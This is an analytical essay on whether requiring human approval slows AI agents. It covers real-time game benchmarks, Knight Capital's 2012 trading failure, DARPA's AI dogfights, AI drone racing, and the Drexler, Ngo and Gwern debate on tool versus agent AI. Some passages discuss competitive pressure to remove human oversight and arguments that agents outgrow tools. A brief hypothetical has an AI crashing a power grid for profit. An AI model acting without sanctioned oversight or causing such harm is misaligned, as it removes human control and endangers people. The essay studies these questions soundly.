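More reasoning can hurt performance in real time. Raising GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning effort from low to high increased its success rate from 42% to 58% when the clock paused, but reduced it from 16% to 8% in real time.

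*The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar reversal between two models. GPT-6.1-sol took about 19 seconds per response. Jev, which picks from a list of options instead of writing out an answer, took 0.52 seconds. Both models played six simple games, including versions of Mario, Snake and Tetris, and were scored out of 100 for progress. GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of the six when the games paused for each response. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.5 points and Jev averaged 13.5.

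A move that is safe when a model starts deciding can be fatal by the time the model acts. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the agent looked at the board. The agent took 824 milliseconds to choose, but the snake moved every 667 milliseconds. By the time the snake turned, it had already moved down a square, and the turn led it into a deadly object.

These experiments support the premise that delay makes players lose fast contests, because they compare the same models on the same tasks with and without delay. The delay comes from the model's own thinking, which also limits how many actions the model can take, as one-at-a-time approval does. In *OmniGameArena* (2026), each player completed only about 18 actions per game when thinking time counted against the game clock, compared with about 42 when it didn't.

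Responding quickly was not enough to score well, however. Pan and colleagues tested ten models that choose from a list. All had average response times under a second, and none averaged more than 16.6 points.

In Tang and colleagues' games, 27 people recruited online completed 72% of the tasks, while the best language-model agent completed 31.7%. The people acted every 0.87 seconds on average, and the agents every 2.9 to 11.1 seconds. Part of the gap may be because the agents received only one picture per second. On the web tasks, the best agent completed 52% and the people 7%, perhaps because the people needed time to understand unfamiliar instructions.

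Removing the person doesn't make a system fast if the AI needs 19 seconds to respond. A supervisor who took one second to approve each of GPT-6.1-sol's choices would add only about 5% to its response time. But the speed argument for removing the supervisor still applies to models like Jev, which are better suited to fast games. The same one-second approval would nearly triple Jev's response time, from 0.52 to 1.52 seconds.

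### The proposed match between Grok and T1

On 25 November 2025, Elon Musk proposed a public test in which Grok 5, a language model from his company xAI, would play the best human League of Legends team in 2026, according to Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025). League of Legends is a fast team game of the same type as Dota 2.

Under Musk's limits, Grok would have to watch the monitor through a camera and see no more than a person with normal vision. Its "reaction latency and click rate" would be "no faster than human", according to GameRevolution. VnExpress' *Elon Musk challenges top League of Legends team to face AI Grok* adds that Grok would have no direct access to the game's code or data. T1, a leading professional team, accepted the challenge, and a co-founder of Riot Games, which makes the game, offered to discuss it. Sheep Esports reports that most people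 who commented expected T1 to win.

The match does not appear to have taken place. Musk was still talking about Grok 5 as a future model in September 2026, according to the Chinese news report *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (IT之家, 2026).

The proposed limits would have dealt with several complaints about AlphaStar and OpenAI Five, provided the click-rate limit covered short bursts as well as the average.

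Human reaction speed may also be a target for a model that reasons in words, rather than a limit that slows it down. At 64 tokens a second, the model can write only 16 tokens in 250 milliseconds. A win under these limits would be good evidence about Grok's decisions, but not about how much is lost by waiting for human approval.

### Slow planners and fast controllers

Developers can have a slow model make plans while a faster system chooses the individual actions. *JEV-Star* pairs GPT-6 with a faster model in this way.

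*AutoPILOT* (2026) lists several other ways to keep a game agent acting while a slow model thinks:

- The model sends a batch of actions, and the agent works through them while the model prepares more.
- The agent keeps following one instruction until a timer runs out or a check finds that it is repeating itself.
- A script carries out a few standard manoeuvres, and the model only decides which to use.
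- The model writes rules in advance for what to do in different situations, so the agent can respond without asking.

Pan and colleagues found weak evidence that planning ahead reduces the harm from delay. Jev scored lower in real time than with pauses in five of the six games. The exception was a game in which a bird flaps through gaps between pipes, where the agent could schedule several flaps in advance. The researchers suggest this may explain the result, but they didn't test it separately.

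The researchers also tried moving the slow model's work out of the game. GPT-6.1-sol acted as a teacher, studying games that Jev had lost and testing other moves from saved positions while the game was paused. It then wrote instructions for Jev, such as to release the jump button in Mario before trying to jump again. Jev tried a draft, the teacher revised it, and the researchers kept the new instructions only if they raised Jev's scores on a separate set of tasks.

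After two rounds, Jev's average score on tasks it had not practised rose from 13.5 to 24.2. Jev played these games without the teacher's help, so the teacher's slowness added no delay.

Testing the advice made a large difference. A version of the teacher that only studied Jev's failures and wrote instructions left the average score at 13.1, slightly below where it had started. When the teacher and Jev both practised before settling on the instructions, the score reached 19.4 after one round.

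A person could take the planner's place in many of these designs, much as players do in Adaptive Command. A human coach could also do the teacher's job between games, when there is no time pressure. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that the coach should test the advice in practice games rather than just watch recordings and write down what went wrong.

### When the person is no longer the slowest part

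Suppose a StarCraft agent has a fast controller that moves the units and a language model that takes 20 seconds to make a new plan. The controller follows the old plan until a new one arrives. A human player takes five seconds to make a plan or to approve the model's.

A player can make a new plan 15 seconds faster than the model can, though the plan may be worse. If the model makes the plans and the player approves them, each plan takes 25 seconds, of which the player's approval takes only 5.

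Approval doesn't have to reduce the number of plans either. The model can start on its next plan while the player checks the last one, so the agent can still get a new plan every 20 seconds, though each one arrives five seconds later.

Those five seconds can still decide a game. Suppose a scout sees an enemy army on its way, and a new plan is useful only if it is ready before the army arrives:

| Time until the army arrives | Model alone (20 s) | Model, then approval (25 s) | Player alone (5 s) |
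|---|---|---|---|
| 3 seconds | Too late | Too late | Too late |
| 15 seconds | Too late | Too late | In time |
| 22 seconds | In time | Too late | In time |
| 40 seconds | In time | In time | In time |

Waiting for human approval makes the plan too late only when the army arrives between 20 and 25 seconds after the scout sees it. If the army arrives sooner, the model is too slow even without approval, and if it arrives later, there is time to make the plan and approve it.

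The player takes five seconds to approve a plan, so the player is faster than the model only while the model needs more than five seconds to make one. If the model becomes ten times faster, it makes a plan in two seconds, and approval brings the total to seven. The player then accounts for most of the wait, as Amdahl's law implies, and limits the agent to one new plan every five seconds. Approval also makes the plan too late for armies that arrive after two to seven seconds, which matters more if attacks usually come with only a few seconds' warning.

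The player could avoid this delay by letting the controller start each new plan immediately and cancelling any that look wrong. The model's plan would then be ready for an army that arrives after 22 seconds, but the controller might spend five seconds carrying out a bad plan before the player stopped it.

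## Whether the lesson carries over to trading, air combat and drone racing

AlphaStar learned by losing millions of practice games, and its loss to MaNa on a live broadcast harmed nobody. Trading firms, air forces and drone-racing teams also use machines that act faster than people, and Gwern's main example of the speed argument is a trading program. But their machines can't always practise as freely, and mistakes can do far more damage.

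### What has to carry over

Games gave AlphaStar and OpenAI Five easily repeated practice, a clear score and known rules. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) gives similar reasons why reinforcement learning suited simulated air combat: the simulation ran much faster than real time, and its fixed rules were easy to turn into rewards. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) adds that an AI can train in an exact replica of the test conditions when the task is a game, but not when it takes place in the physical world.

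These conditions affect whether an AI can learn to beat people. The decision to let it act without review also depends on how much harm a failure would do.

| Contest | Cheap simulated practice | Clear score | Known rules | Cost of a bad failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II and Dota 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | One match |
| Trading | Partly, because recorded prices don't react to new orders | Profit, though rare risks are hard to score | Mostly | Possibly the whole firm |
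| Air combat | Yes for flying, less so for an enemy's tactics | Yes in a duel, less so in a war | No | Aircraft and lives |
| Drone racing | Yes, with corrections from real flights | Yes | Yes | One heat and perhaps a drone |

### Trading

On 1 August 2012, a faulty program at the American broker Knight Capital made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. A person approving one trade a second without a break would have needed 46 days to approve them all.

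The program, called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to stock exchanges. It followed fixed instructions and was not an AI that had learned to trade. The case is therefore evidence of what can happen when software acts without approval, but not of how well an AI decides.

The US markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the events in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013):

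| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2003 | Knight stops using a function called Power Peg but leaves its code on the servers. |
| 2005 | Knight moves the counter that told Power Peg when an order was complete, and doesn't retest the function. |
| From 27 July 2012 | Knight installs new code on SMARS's eight servers, but a technician misses one. |
| 1 August, 8:01 am | An internal system begins sending staff e-mails that mention a Power Peg error. It sends 97 before the market opens. |
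| 9:30 am | The market opens. The eighth server runs Power Peg, which keeps sending orders because it can't tell when to stop. |
| The next 45 minutes | Staff look for the fault while SMARS keeps trading. They remove the new code from the seven working servers, which makes those servers run Power Peg too. |

While processing just 212 customer orders, SMARS left Knight holding about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing about $3.15 billion of others it had sold without owning. Knight lost more than $460 million, an average of over $10 million per minute of trading. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), the loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy.

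People were on the loop throughout. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring tool gave no automatic warnings, didn't display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. The staff didn't know what was wrong, and they had no rule requiring them to stop trading before looking for the cause. They had 45 minutes to act, so slow reflexes were not the problem.

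Having a person approve each customer order wouldn't have helped either, because the 212 orders were legitimate and the fault lay in how SMARS carried them out. When the fault is in execution, moving a person to slower, higher-level decisions loses the benefit of oversight.

An automatic limit could have stopped the trading much sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares, but hadn't connected it to anything that could block an order. If the $6.65 billion of positions had built up evenly over 45 minutes, they would have grown by about $2.5 million a second and passed the limit within a second. People can take days to choose such a limit, and a computer can then enforce it without waiting for them.

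The SEC also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders that left SMARS with those that entered it. That check would have targeted the specific fault that occurred, whereas a limit on losses or positions works even when nobody has foreseen the fault.

Stock exchanges use another kind of advance limit, called a circuit breaker, which pauses trading in a stock when its price moves by a set amount. It protects the market rather than a particular firm, and can miss a fault that is spread across many stocks. Knight traded 154 stocks that morning. In 37 of them, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half the trading. A circuit breaker set at 10% could have paused trading in those 37 while Knight went on losing money in others.

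Knight's experience doesn't show how much a firm would lose by waiting for human approval, because the SEC did not compare SMARS, Knight's automatic trading system, with a supervised version. Knight evidently found automatic trading useful, since SMARS handled at least 1% of all trading in listed US shares.

### Air combat

Fighter pilots also have little time to approve an AI's actions. In tests over California, an AI-controlled aircraft and a crewed one came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. An aircraft at that speed covers 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds.

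The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, began with simulated dogfights. In its AlphaDogfight Trials, eight teams built AIs to fly F-16s against each other, and the winner then fought a human pilot. The trials prepared for a larger programme in which AI would handle "lower-order operations" while pilots directed strategy (DARPA, 2019).

The winning AI was Falco, from a small company, Heron Systems. Its developers trained it for about five weeks against a league of 102 other agents. On 20 August 2020 it beat an experienced F-16 instructor, call sign Banger, by five fights to none. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*, Banger never fired a shot.

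The result led to a dispute much like the one over AlphaStar. Falco liked to attack head-on as the two aircraft approached each other, and commentators credited it with "superhuman aiming ability". Aviation Week's *DARPA* lists several features of the simulation that affected the contest:

- Falco received perfect information about both aircraft.
- Neither side fired a normal gun. An aircraft did damage by keeping its opponent inside a cone one degree wide and 3,000 feet long, so Falco never had to learn when to pull the trigger.
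- The simulation didn't enforce the training rules that keep aircraft at least 500 feet apart and forbid some head-on shots. Both sides broke them routinely, but Banger said that habits from training made him less comfortable taking such risks.
- Banger sat in a chair and didn't have to endure the crushing forces of hard turns, which spared him a difficulty he would have faced in a real fight.

DeMay and colleagues, who worked on the trials, say they designed the pilot's virtual-reality display to match the information the AI received. But the pilot needed time to read the display, while Falco could use exact numbers immediately.

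As with AlphaStar's action cap, a higher action rate did not guarantee better play in air combat. Falco adjusted its controls about ten times a second, while many of its rivals seemed to do so about 50 times. Its lead developer, Benjamin Bell, credited its smooth control, which required it to predict its own path for the next three seconds. In the final against Lockheed Martin's AI, Falco won 16 fights and lost 4.

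A person still couldn't have approved ten adjustments a second. The far end of the cone was only about 52 feet across, roughly the length of an F-16, so a shot approved a second late would often have missed. Approving a head-on attack before the aircraft met would not have affected Falco's aim. The trials didn't test human approval at either stage.

Banger learned between fights, but the rules barred Falco from learning during the event. In the last fight, Banger flew close to the minimum altitude, where Heron's agents had often crashed in earlier trials, and survived longer before losing. With only five fights, he had little time to find a weakness.

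The US Air Force later put AI in control of a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16. After the first AI flights in December 2022, DARPA's programme manager said the team had found no major problems but "some differences" from the simulations, according to TweakReviews' *AI moves into fighters and wins*. The engineers had to keep adapting the system, and Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

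In September 2023 the X-62A fought mock battles against a human-piloted F-16. The testers began with defensive manoeuvres, then moved to head-on attacks. DARPA didn't say which aircraft won, according to a report in The Verge quoted by Big Medium. The flights are therefore evidence that an AI can control a fighter in close combat, but not that it can beat a person in a real aircraft.

Safety pilots sat aboard the X-62A with a switch that could disengage the AI, so they were on the loop. Kohler reports that they never had to use the switch during the dogfights. That arrangement suits a test, where a pilot can end the exercise if something looks wrong. In a real battle, disengaging the AI at the wrong moment might be as dangerous as letting it continue.

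*Up to Speed* (Strauss, 2024) describes an Air Force plan for more than 1,000 uncrewed warplanes, the first operating by 2028. Officials promised that people would always oversee the use of weapons. If that means approving every shot, the delay could cause the aircraft to lose a close-range gunfight, but if a person only has to approve a target before the attack, the aircraft could still turn and aim at machine speed.

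### Drone racing

In drone racing, quadcopters fly through a series of gates at more than 100 kilometres an hour. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone travels about 6 metres in 220 milliseconds, the average reaction time of an expert pilot, and 28 metres in one second.

Human pilots steer by watching live video from the drone's camera. Swift, the system that Kaufmann and colleagues built at the University of Zurich, flies using its own camera, motion sensors and computer, and reacts in 40 milliseconds. It trained in simulation for 50 minutes. The researchers then recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, measured how it differed from the simulation, added those differences to the simulation, and continued training.

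Swift raced three champions on an indoor track after they had practised there for a week:

| Opponent | Swift's wins | Swift's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Alex Vanover | 5 | 4 |
| Thomas Bitmatta | 4 | 3 |
| Marvin Schaepper | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 15 | 10 |

Swift's 15 wins in 25 races don't alone prove that it was better, because a racer has about a one in five chance of winning at least that many against an equally good opponent. Swift's speed advantage is clearer, since its best race took 17.465 seconds and the best human race took 17.956.

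On average, Swift left the starting podium 120 milliseconds before the human pilots, which is about a quarter of the gap between those two times. It also took tighter turns. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that it planned further ahead than people, who usually think no further than the next gate. That would be an advantage in judgement, but quick reactions may also have helped Swift fly closer to the gates.

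The human pilots had some advantages too. Their cameras refreshed 120 times a second, compared with 30 for Swift's. They could also slow down to avoid a crash when they were well ahead, whereas Swift had no data on its opponent's position and always flew to minimize its expected time. Eight of its ten losses came from hitting a gate or the other drone, and two from being slower.

Swift's training relied on a motion-capture system around the track. *On Your Own* (2025) describes a drone that outperformed professional pilots in an arena with motion capture, but was only "competitive" against a champion in one without it. Training in a laboratory with precise tracking can therefore make a machine look more capable than it would be elsewhere.

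The organisers of a race in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 removed much of that help. They supplied the drones, each with a single forward-facing camera, and banned external tracking. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) contrasts this race with earlier AI victories on the machines' "home turf" of structured environments.

The winning system, MonoRace, came from Delft University of Technology. A small neural network sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, *MonoRace*, 2026). MonoRace beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. It finished its first two heats in 17.18 and 16.59 seconds, while no human in the tournament finished in under 19.

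None of those three champions finished their heat against MonoRace, and MonoRace didn't finish the final either. The pilots may have taken more risks to keep up with it, but the results also show how often avoiding a crash decides a race. In a separate race among four AI drones, MonoRace couldn't detect the others, so it flew into a slower one and came third.

In January 2026, the human pilot MinChan Kim of South Korea beat an AI drone from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi by five heats to four. Bernama reports that the institute's team had set the fastest AI lap of the championship, at 12.032 seconds. In the deciding heat, the drone clipped a gate and couldn't recover.

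In *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, the institute's own account, Dajani (2026) says that Kim often let the AI take an early lead while he flew cleanly. A researcher on the losing team said that Kim could recover after a fall but the AI's drone could not, and that unfamiliar lighting and disturbances from nearby drones could also make it lose control. One contest decided by a single heat is weak evidence that people are still better, but the AI's weaknesses match those Kaufmann and colleagues reported in Swift.

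No person approved these drones' movements during a race. MonoRace's network could have sent about 8,300 sets of motor commands in its fastest run of 16.56 seconds, and approving them at one a second would have taken more than two hours. Between flights, the engineers adjusted the camera settings and chose which network to use.

The choice of network could matter more than a faster reaction. Bahnam and colleagues had trained several networks, some faster and some more cautious, and used their fastest against the human pilots. Neither drone finished the final, so a slower network that completed the course would have won, unless the human pilot had also flown more carefully against a slower opponent. An engineer could choose the network before each heat without delaying the drone.

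The air combat and drone racing tests and the record of Knight's trading show how fast the machines act and, in some cases, how well they perform against people. None of them compares the same machine with and without human approval, so the speed penalty of requiring approval remains unmeasured.

### When the fastest system is the wrong choice

MonoRace's networks illustrate why the best system for winning a race may be a poor choice for other work. The network that won the competition's time trial, in which each AI team flew alone, completed five of its seven flights (71%). The most reliable network took about 23 seconds instead of 17, but completed 88% of its 43 flights. The comparison is rough because sensor faults caused both of the faster network's crashes, and the researchers later found a way to handle such faults. Still, a hospital delivering medicine by drone would probably accept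 a flight six seconds longer if it made a crash less likely.

A win rate also counts every loss equally, whereas in trading one mistake can lose more than years of small improvements have earned.

Suppose a trading firm makes an extra $1 million a day by removing a human check. A failure like Knight's, which lost $460 million, would wipe out the gain from 460 trading days, or nearly two years. Removing the check would therefore be profitable only if it led to such failures less than about once every two years. Even that rate would be too high if a failure bankrupted the firm, because it couldn't earn the money back.

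A few months of successful trading is too little data for a firm to estimate how often such a rare failure happens. An agent that makes a disastrous mistake once every 500 days on average would have about an 82% chance of getting through its first 100 days without one. The firm might take that clean record as proof that the check was unnecessary.

A mistake can also harm other people. Knight's trades moved share prices, so some investors unconnected to the firm got worse prices. In air combat, a mistaken attack could kill civilians or start a wider conflict, and later victories would not undo that. An air force might therefore reasonably accept a system that loses more duels if it is less likely to attack the wrong aircraft.

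### Competition and shared rules

A firm or an air force may know that human review is worthwhile and still abandon it because a rival has done so. The rival benefits from speed immediately, while the disaster that review is meant to prevent may never happen. DeMay and colleagues expect future battles to take place "at machine speeds", but with machines working with people rather than replacing them.

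Suppose two trading firms each have to decide whether to keep a slow safety check. The table gives one firm's average yearly profit in millions of dollars, including the cost of accidents:

| | Rival keeps the check | Rival removes the check |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps the check | 10 | 6 |
| Firm removes the check | 13 | 8 |

Whatever the rival does, the firm earns more by removing its check. The rival faces the same choice, so both remove their checks and each earns $8 million, although each would have earned $10 million if both had kept them.

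Suppose a regulator fines any firm that removes the check $4 million. Removing it then brings in $9 million if the rival keeps its check and $4 million if the rival doesn't. Keeping the check is better in both cases, and the rule makes both firms richer. But if the regulator catches only half of the firms that break the rule, the average fine falls to $2 million, and removing the check pays again if the rival keeps its own.

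The SEC already had a rule of this kind, Rule 15c3-5, which it adopted in 2010. It requires every broker with direct market access to have controls that block mistaken orders and orders beyond preset limits. Each broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Since the rule covers all such brokers, none should gain an advantage by leaving the controls out. Automatic controls are also much faster than human approval, so brokers have less reason to avoid them.

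Knight's loss showed the weakness of relying on a rule alone. The rule had applied for about a year when SMARS failed, and Knight's reviewers had concluded that the firm complied. They had checked that its existing controls worked but not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The SEC imposed its $12 million fine more than a year after the loss.

Regulators can tighten such rules after an accident. Gandel (2012), in *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes*, remarked a week after the loss that the rules for high-frequency traders were changing very fast. Drone racing is even easier to regulate, because the organisers supply the drones and can disqualify a team that adds a forbidden sensor.

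No regulator has that power over all air forces. The training rules that AlphaDogfight left out apply to both pilots in an exercise but not in real combat. Countries could agree that a person must approve every attack, but each would have reason to suspect the others of cheating, because the approval step might be a few lines of software that an air force could remove after inspection, once a war began.

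## Whether fast action needs a general goal-directed agent

An air force could let an AI steer and aim at machine speed without letting it decide the war's aims. The word "agent" obscures this possibility because it combines acting without approval with pursuing broad goals across many tasks and long periods. If the speed argument is right, developers have a reason to build systems that act without approval, but many of the worst fears about advanced AI also depend on those systems pursuing broad goals.

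### Separating the two properties

*Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works, lists autonomy, complex goals, memory and coordination with other systems among the attributes of "agentic AI". In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade autonomy, goal complexity and generality on separate scales. Autonomy runs from A.0, for a system that can act only as its user dictates, to A.5, for one that performs every task without oversight. Goal complexity runs from GC.0, for no goal, to GC.5, for a system that can generate its own goals without limit. They give AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, a low grade for generality and a GC.2 for goal complexity, which means it has a single goal that takes a complex sequence of actions.

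The autonomy scale mixes the number of tasks a system automates with the amount of oversight it gets. A thermostat automates one task, which suggests A.1, but nobody oversees how it does that task, which suggests A.5. It is simpler to ask who approves a system's actions and, separately, how broad its goals are.

| System | Who approves its actions? | How broad are its goals? |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | No one | Keep a room near one temperature |
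| Aimbot | No one | Point a gun at an enemy |
| AlphaStar | No one during a match | Win a match of StarCraft II |
| OpenAI Five | No one during a match | Win a match of Dota 2 |
| General assistant that asks first | Its user | Many kinds of work, some lasting days |
| General assistant that doesn't ask | No one | The same |

The thermostat needs almost no intelligence to act without approval. An aimbot, a program that cheats at shooting games by aiming the player's gun, aims faster than any person can. It could beat a champion in a gunfight without any strategy, while the cheating player decides where to go. The assistant that asks first has broad goals but needs approval to act on them, and removing that requirement changes only its freedom to act.

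AlphaStar and OpenAI Five are much more capable than an aimbot, but their goals are almost as narrow. Training rewarded them only for what happened within a match. Neither system could have played the other's game. Even within their own games, AlphaStar needed a separate agent for each race, and OpenAI Five needed weeks of extra training for new heroes.

### Does planning within a match count?

Unlike a thermostat, OpenAI Five may plan. If it works towards an outcome for minutes, it is fair to call it goal-directed, which makes it look more like a general agent.

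Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, looked for plans in the network's memory, a set of numbers it updates as it plays. They trained small extra networks to use this memory to predict later events, such as which enemy building the team would destroy.

OpenAI Five trained on slices of the game lasting 34 seconds, which are too short to show how a longer plan turns out. The researchers therefore gave each step a label that gets smaller the further away the event is:

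y_t = max(γ · y_{t+1}, x_t)

Here x_t is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise, and γ is 1 − 1/900. An event 60 seconds (about 450 steps) away gives a label of about 0.61. If a slice ended before the event, the extra network's prediction at that point replaced the missing label.

Raiman and colleagues report evidence of planning 30 to 90 seconds ahead. In the first game against OG, the extra networks predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to complete it. In the second game, they stopped predicting a further attack once an enemy hero arrived to defend.

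Predicting an event from the network's memory doesn't prove that the network planned it. Berner and colleagues ask whether the system plans to attack a tower or just deals as much damage as it can in the next few seconds. The extra networks also predicted when the enemy would destroy the team's own buildings, which OpenAI Five was not planning. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) found that access to an agent's internal state moderately improved predictions of its next five actions, even for agents that don't plan.

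OpenAI Five's training is better evidence that distant goals mattered. Raiman and colleagues give a discount factor of 1 − 1/6300 per step, or a horizon of about 14 minutes. Agents trained with longer horizons also won more games in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI Five therefore probably pursued objectives minutes away, whether or not its memory held anything like a plan.

That justifies a higher grade for goal complexity, but not for generality. A system can pursue a goal for 14 minutes in Dota and still have no goals outside the game. The objection is more serious when the contest is longer and less contained. An AI trained to win a military campaign would also have no goals beyond the campaign, but the campaign could last for years and affect millions of people.

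### Drexler's alternative to a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argues that AI could eventually do any task people want without any one system being a general agent. He calls this model comprehensive AI services. Each service does a bounded task, such as translating a sentence, steering a car, coordinating other services, or developing new ones when people need them.

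Some of the services Drexler describes are agents that act in the world, but he considers a single self-modifying agent with open-ended goals unnecessary. Gwern summarises his view as a prediction that narrow "tool AI" will win economically, but this summary leaves out the services that act.

Drexler's main reason is that people value AI for what it does, and no single job needs every ability. Unneeded abilities use computing power, so developers who optimise a system for one job will tend to remove them. He compares this to vehicles, since no single design has both a racing car's speed and a bus's passenger capacity.

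Fast games fit this argument well. AlphaStar, a specialist system, chose its actions far faster than the general-purpose language models in the Orak tests.

A narrow goal can still lead to drastic behaviour. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that a machine trying to play the best possible chess might convert all available resources into chess-playing machinery. Drexler replies that such schemes offer no benefit when a task is limited in scope and time. AlphaStar could only issue game commands, and its matches lasted minutes, so it could not have acquired more computers or benefited from doing so.

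### What Drexler says about speed

Drexler accepts the speed argument for what he calls tactical tasks, such as guiding missiles and high-frequency trading. He expects competition to favour direct AI control in these tasks, and says failing to use it may lead to losses.

He doesn't think this gives people much reason to hand over strategy, where quality matters more than speed. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. People can also choose a strategy slowly and include fast responses in it. For example, the United States has revised its nuclear strategy over decades, and it allows for an immediate counterstrike.

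Approving responses in advance is close to having a StarCraft supervisor approve a plan while AlphaStar controls the units. It works best when people can foresee the situations that will need a fast response. A false alarm can also trigger an approved response, and there may be no time to check whether the alarm is real.

Drexler thinks surprises that demand an immediate change of strategy will be rare. If one does occur, he says, a leader could scan a menu of options and make "a quick, gut choice". A human would still make the decision, but a person choosing in a hurry is unlikely to catch a subtle mistake in the options.

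Bounded services can also do great harm when they act without approval, as Knight Capital's order-routing program did. Drexler himself warns that a system with internet access that learns to maximise the money flowing into certain accounts might find that crashing a power grid is profitable.

### Would one integrated agent win?

Richard Ngo's *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) argues against Drexler that powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weaker ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Ngo thinks services may well replace people in most difficult jobs before anyone builds a single superhuman general system, but he expects unified agents to overtake services eventually.

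Many tasks don't divide neatly between separate services. To write comments on Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and update it while writing. It is hard to see how one service could do the understanding and another the writing. Many tasks also need the same abilities, so it may be more efficient to put those abilities in one system that can learn new tasks quickly.

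Ngo also argues that services perform worse if people have to specify what each part does and how the parts communicate. Systems trained end to end, in which one network learns the whole task from input to output, were already beating systems with parts designed by people.

In his report, Drexler notes that end-to-end training needs a measure of success, and he doubts that one system could efficiently learn conversation, driving and AI research that way. A general agent would also need all the abilities that separate AI services have, plus a way to coordinate them. As he puts it, "Hiding requirements in a black box does not make them go away." But he concedes that there is no clear boundary between safe services and unsafe agents, and that someone will probably build general agents unless others prevent it.

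The games give each side some support. Raiman and colleagues point out that AlphaStar and OpenAI Five learned without a built-in hierarchy of plans and smaller actions, although many researchers had thought long games would require one. A single AlphaStar network managed both the economy and the individual Stalkers, which supports Ngo's point about end-to-end training. But Drexler would also expect end-to-end training to work on a task like StarCraft, because a match has one clear measure of success.

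JEV-Star gives some support for using separate parts, since its slow planner and fast controller together did much better than the controller alone. However, its developers didn't compare the pair with a single integrated system.

Ngo also expects pressure to remove people from slow decisions. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's strategic advice, or on another AI's execution of it, Ngo sees no reason for the company to keep them. The AIs might then merge into one system with a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Ngo says Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

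This argument doesn't depend on speed, because a StarCraft supervisor who never improved a plan would be as redundant as the executive. But competitors would gain little by removing a supervisor who causes no delay and rarely overrules a good plan, so a company or an army might keep one as protection against rare disasters.

### Can an agent always match a tool?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern offers a "trivial proof" that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool. An agent can act as a tool by choosing only to communicate, and it can do better than a tool when taking other actions helps.

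In mathematical terms, the strategies available to a tool are a subset of those available to an agent. If V measures how well a strategy performs, then

max V (agent's strategies) ≥ max V (tool's strategies)

This holds for the best possible strategies, but training may not find them. Gwern therefore limits the claim to agents that have enough data to learn when to stop acting and enough time for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the downsides.

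DeepMind's experiment with action caps illustrates why the conditions matter. The AlphaStar agent without a cap had every option the capped agent had, but after training it was weaker than the capped agent.

To illustrate the condition about time, suppose a tool earns $10 a day. An agent earns $8 a day for its first 100 days while it experiments, then $10.50 a day. It falls $200 behind and recovers 50 cents a day, so it catches up only on day 500. For a job that lasts a year, the tool is the better choice.

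Learning when to stop and ask a person is especially hard if the mistakes are rare and disastrous. An agent could match a supervised tool by asking whenever review is worthwhile, but it may never have seen the kind of mistake that should make it ask. A tool's user doesn't have to rely on the tool to decide when review is needed.

Gwern's idea of agency is also broad enough to include choosing which part of an image to examine, how long to compute and which examples to learn from. An AI can do all of these without broad goals, or while a person approves everything it does in the outside world.

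One of Gwern's examples is AlphaGo, which first learned to predict human moves, as a tool would, and then improved from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself. AlphaStar also improved greatly once it began to play. This is good evidence that acting during training helps an AI learn, but a system trained this way can still be used as a tool. For example, chess programs that learned through self-play can suggest moves to a person instead of making them.

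The proof therefore doesn't establish that a finished system has to act without approval. Gwern's separate argument about delay is more relevant to that question. Gwern also acknowledges that someone could accept the proof and still believe that the best tools are as intelligent as the best agents.

### Barak's division of labour

The computer scientist Boaz Barak replied that tools and agents specialise more than they compete. He claims that most of an AI's intelligence comes from learning to make predictions on a fixed set of data, which he considers the most effective way to turn computing power into intelligence. A model can't make trillions of small adjustments if it has to act and wait for a reward each time. He agrees that agents are useful and doesn't argue that people must always be in the loop.

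Barak calls the resulting predictor an "intelligence forklift". He says that training it takes 99.9% of the computing power used to train a chatbot such as GPT-3.5, and that a light "adapter" makes it useful for chat. Developers can also build an agent by adding a light adapter to the predictor.

OpenAI Five is a clear exception to Barak's account, because it learned without human games. AlphaStar fits the account a little better, since imitation alone made it a good player, though not a Grandmaster. But games are unusually well suited to learning by acting. A system that had to wait months to find out whether a business plan worked would depend much more on existing data.

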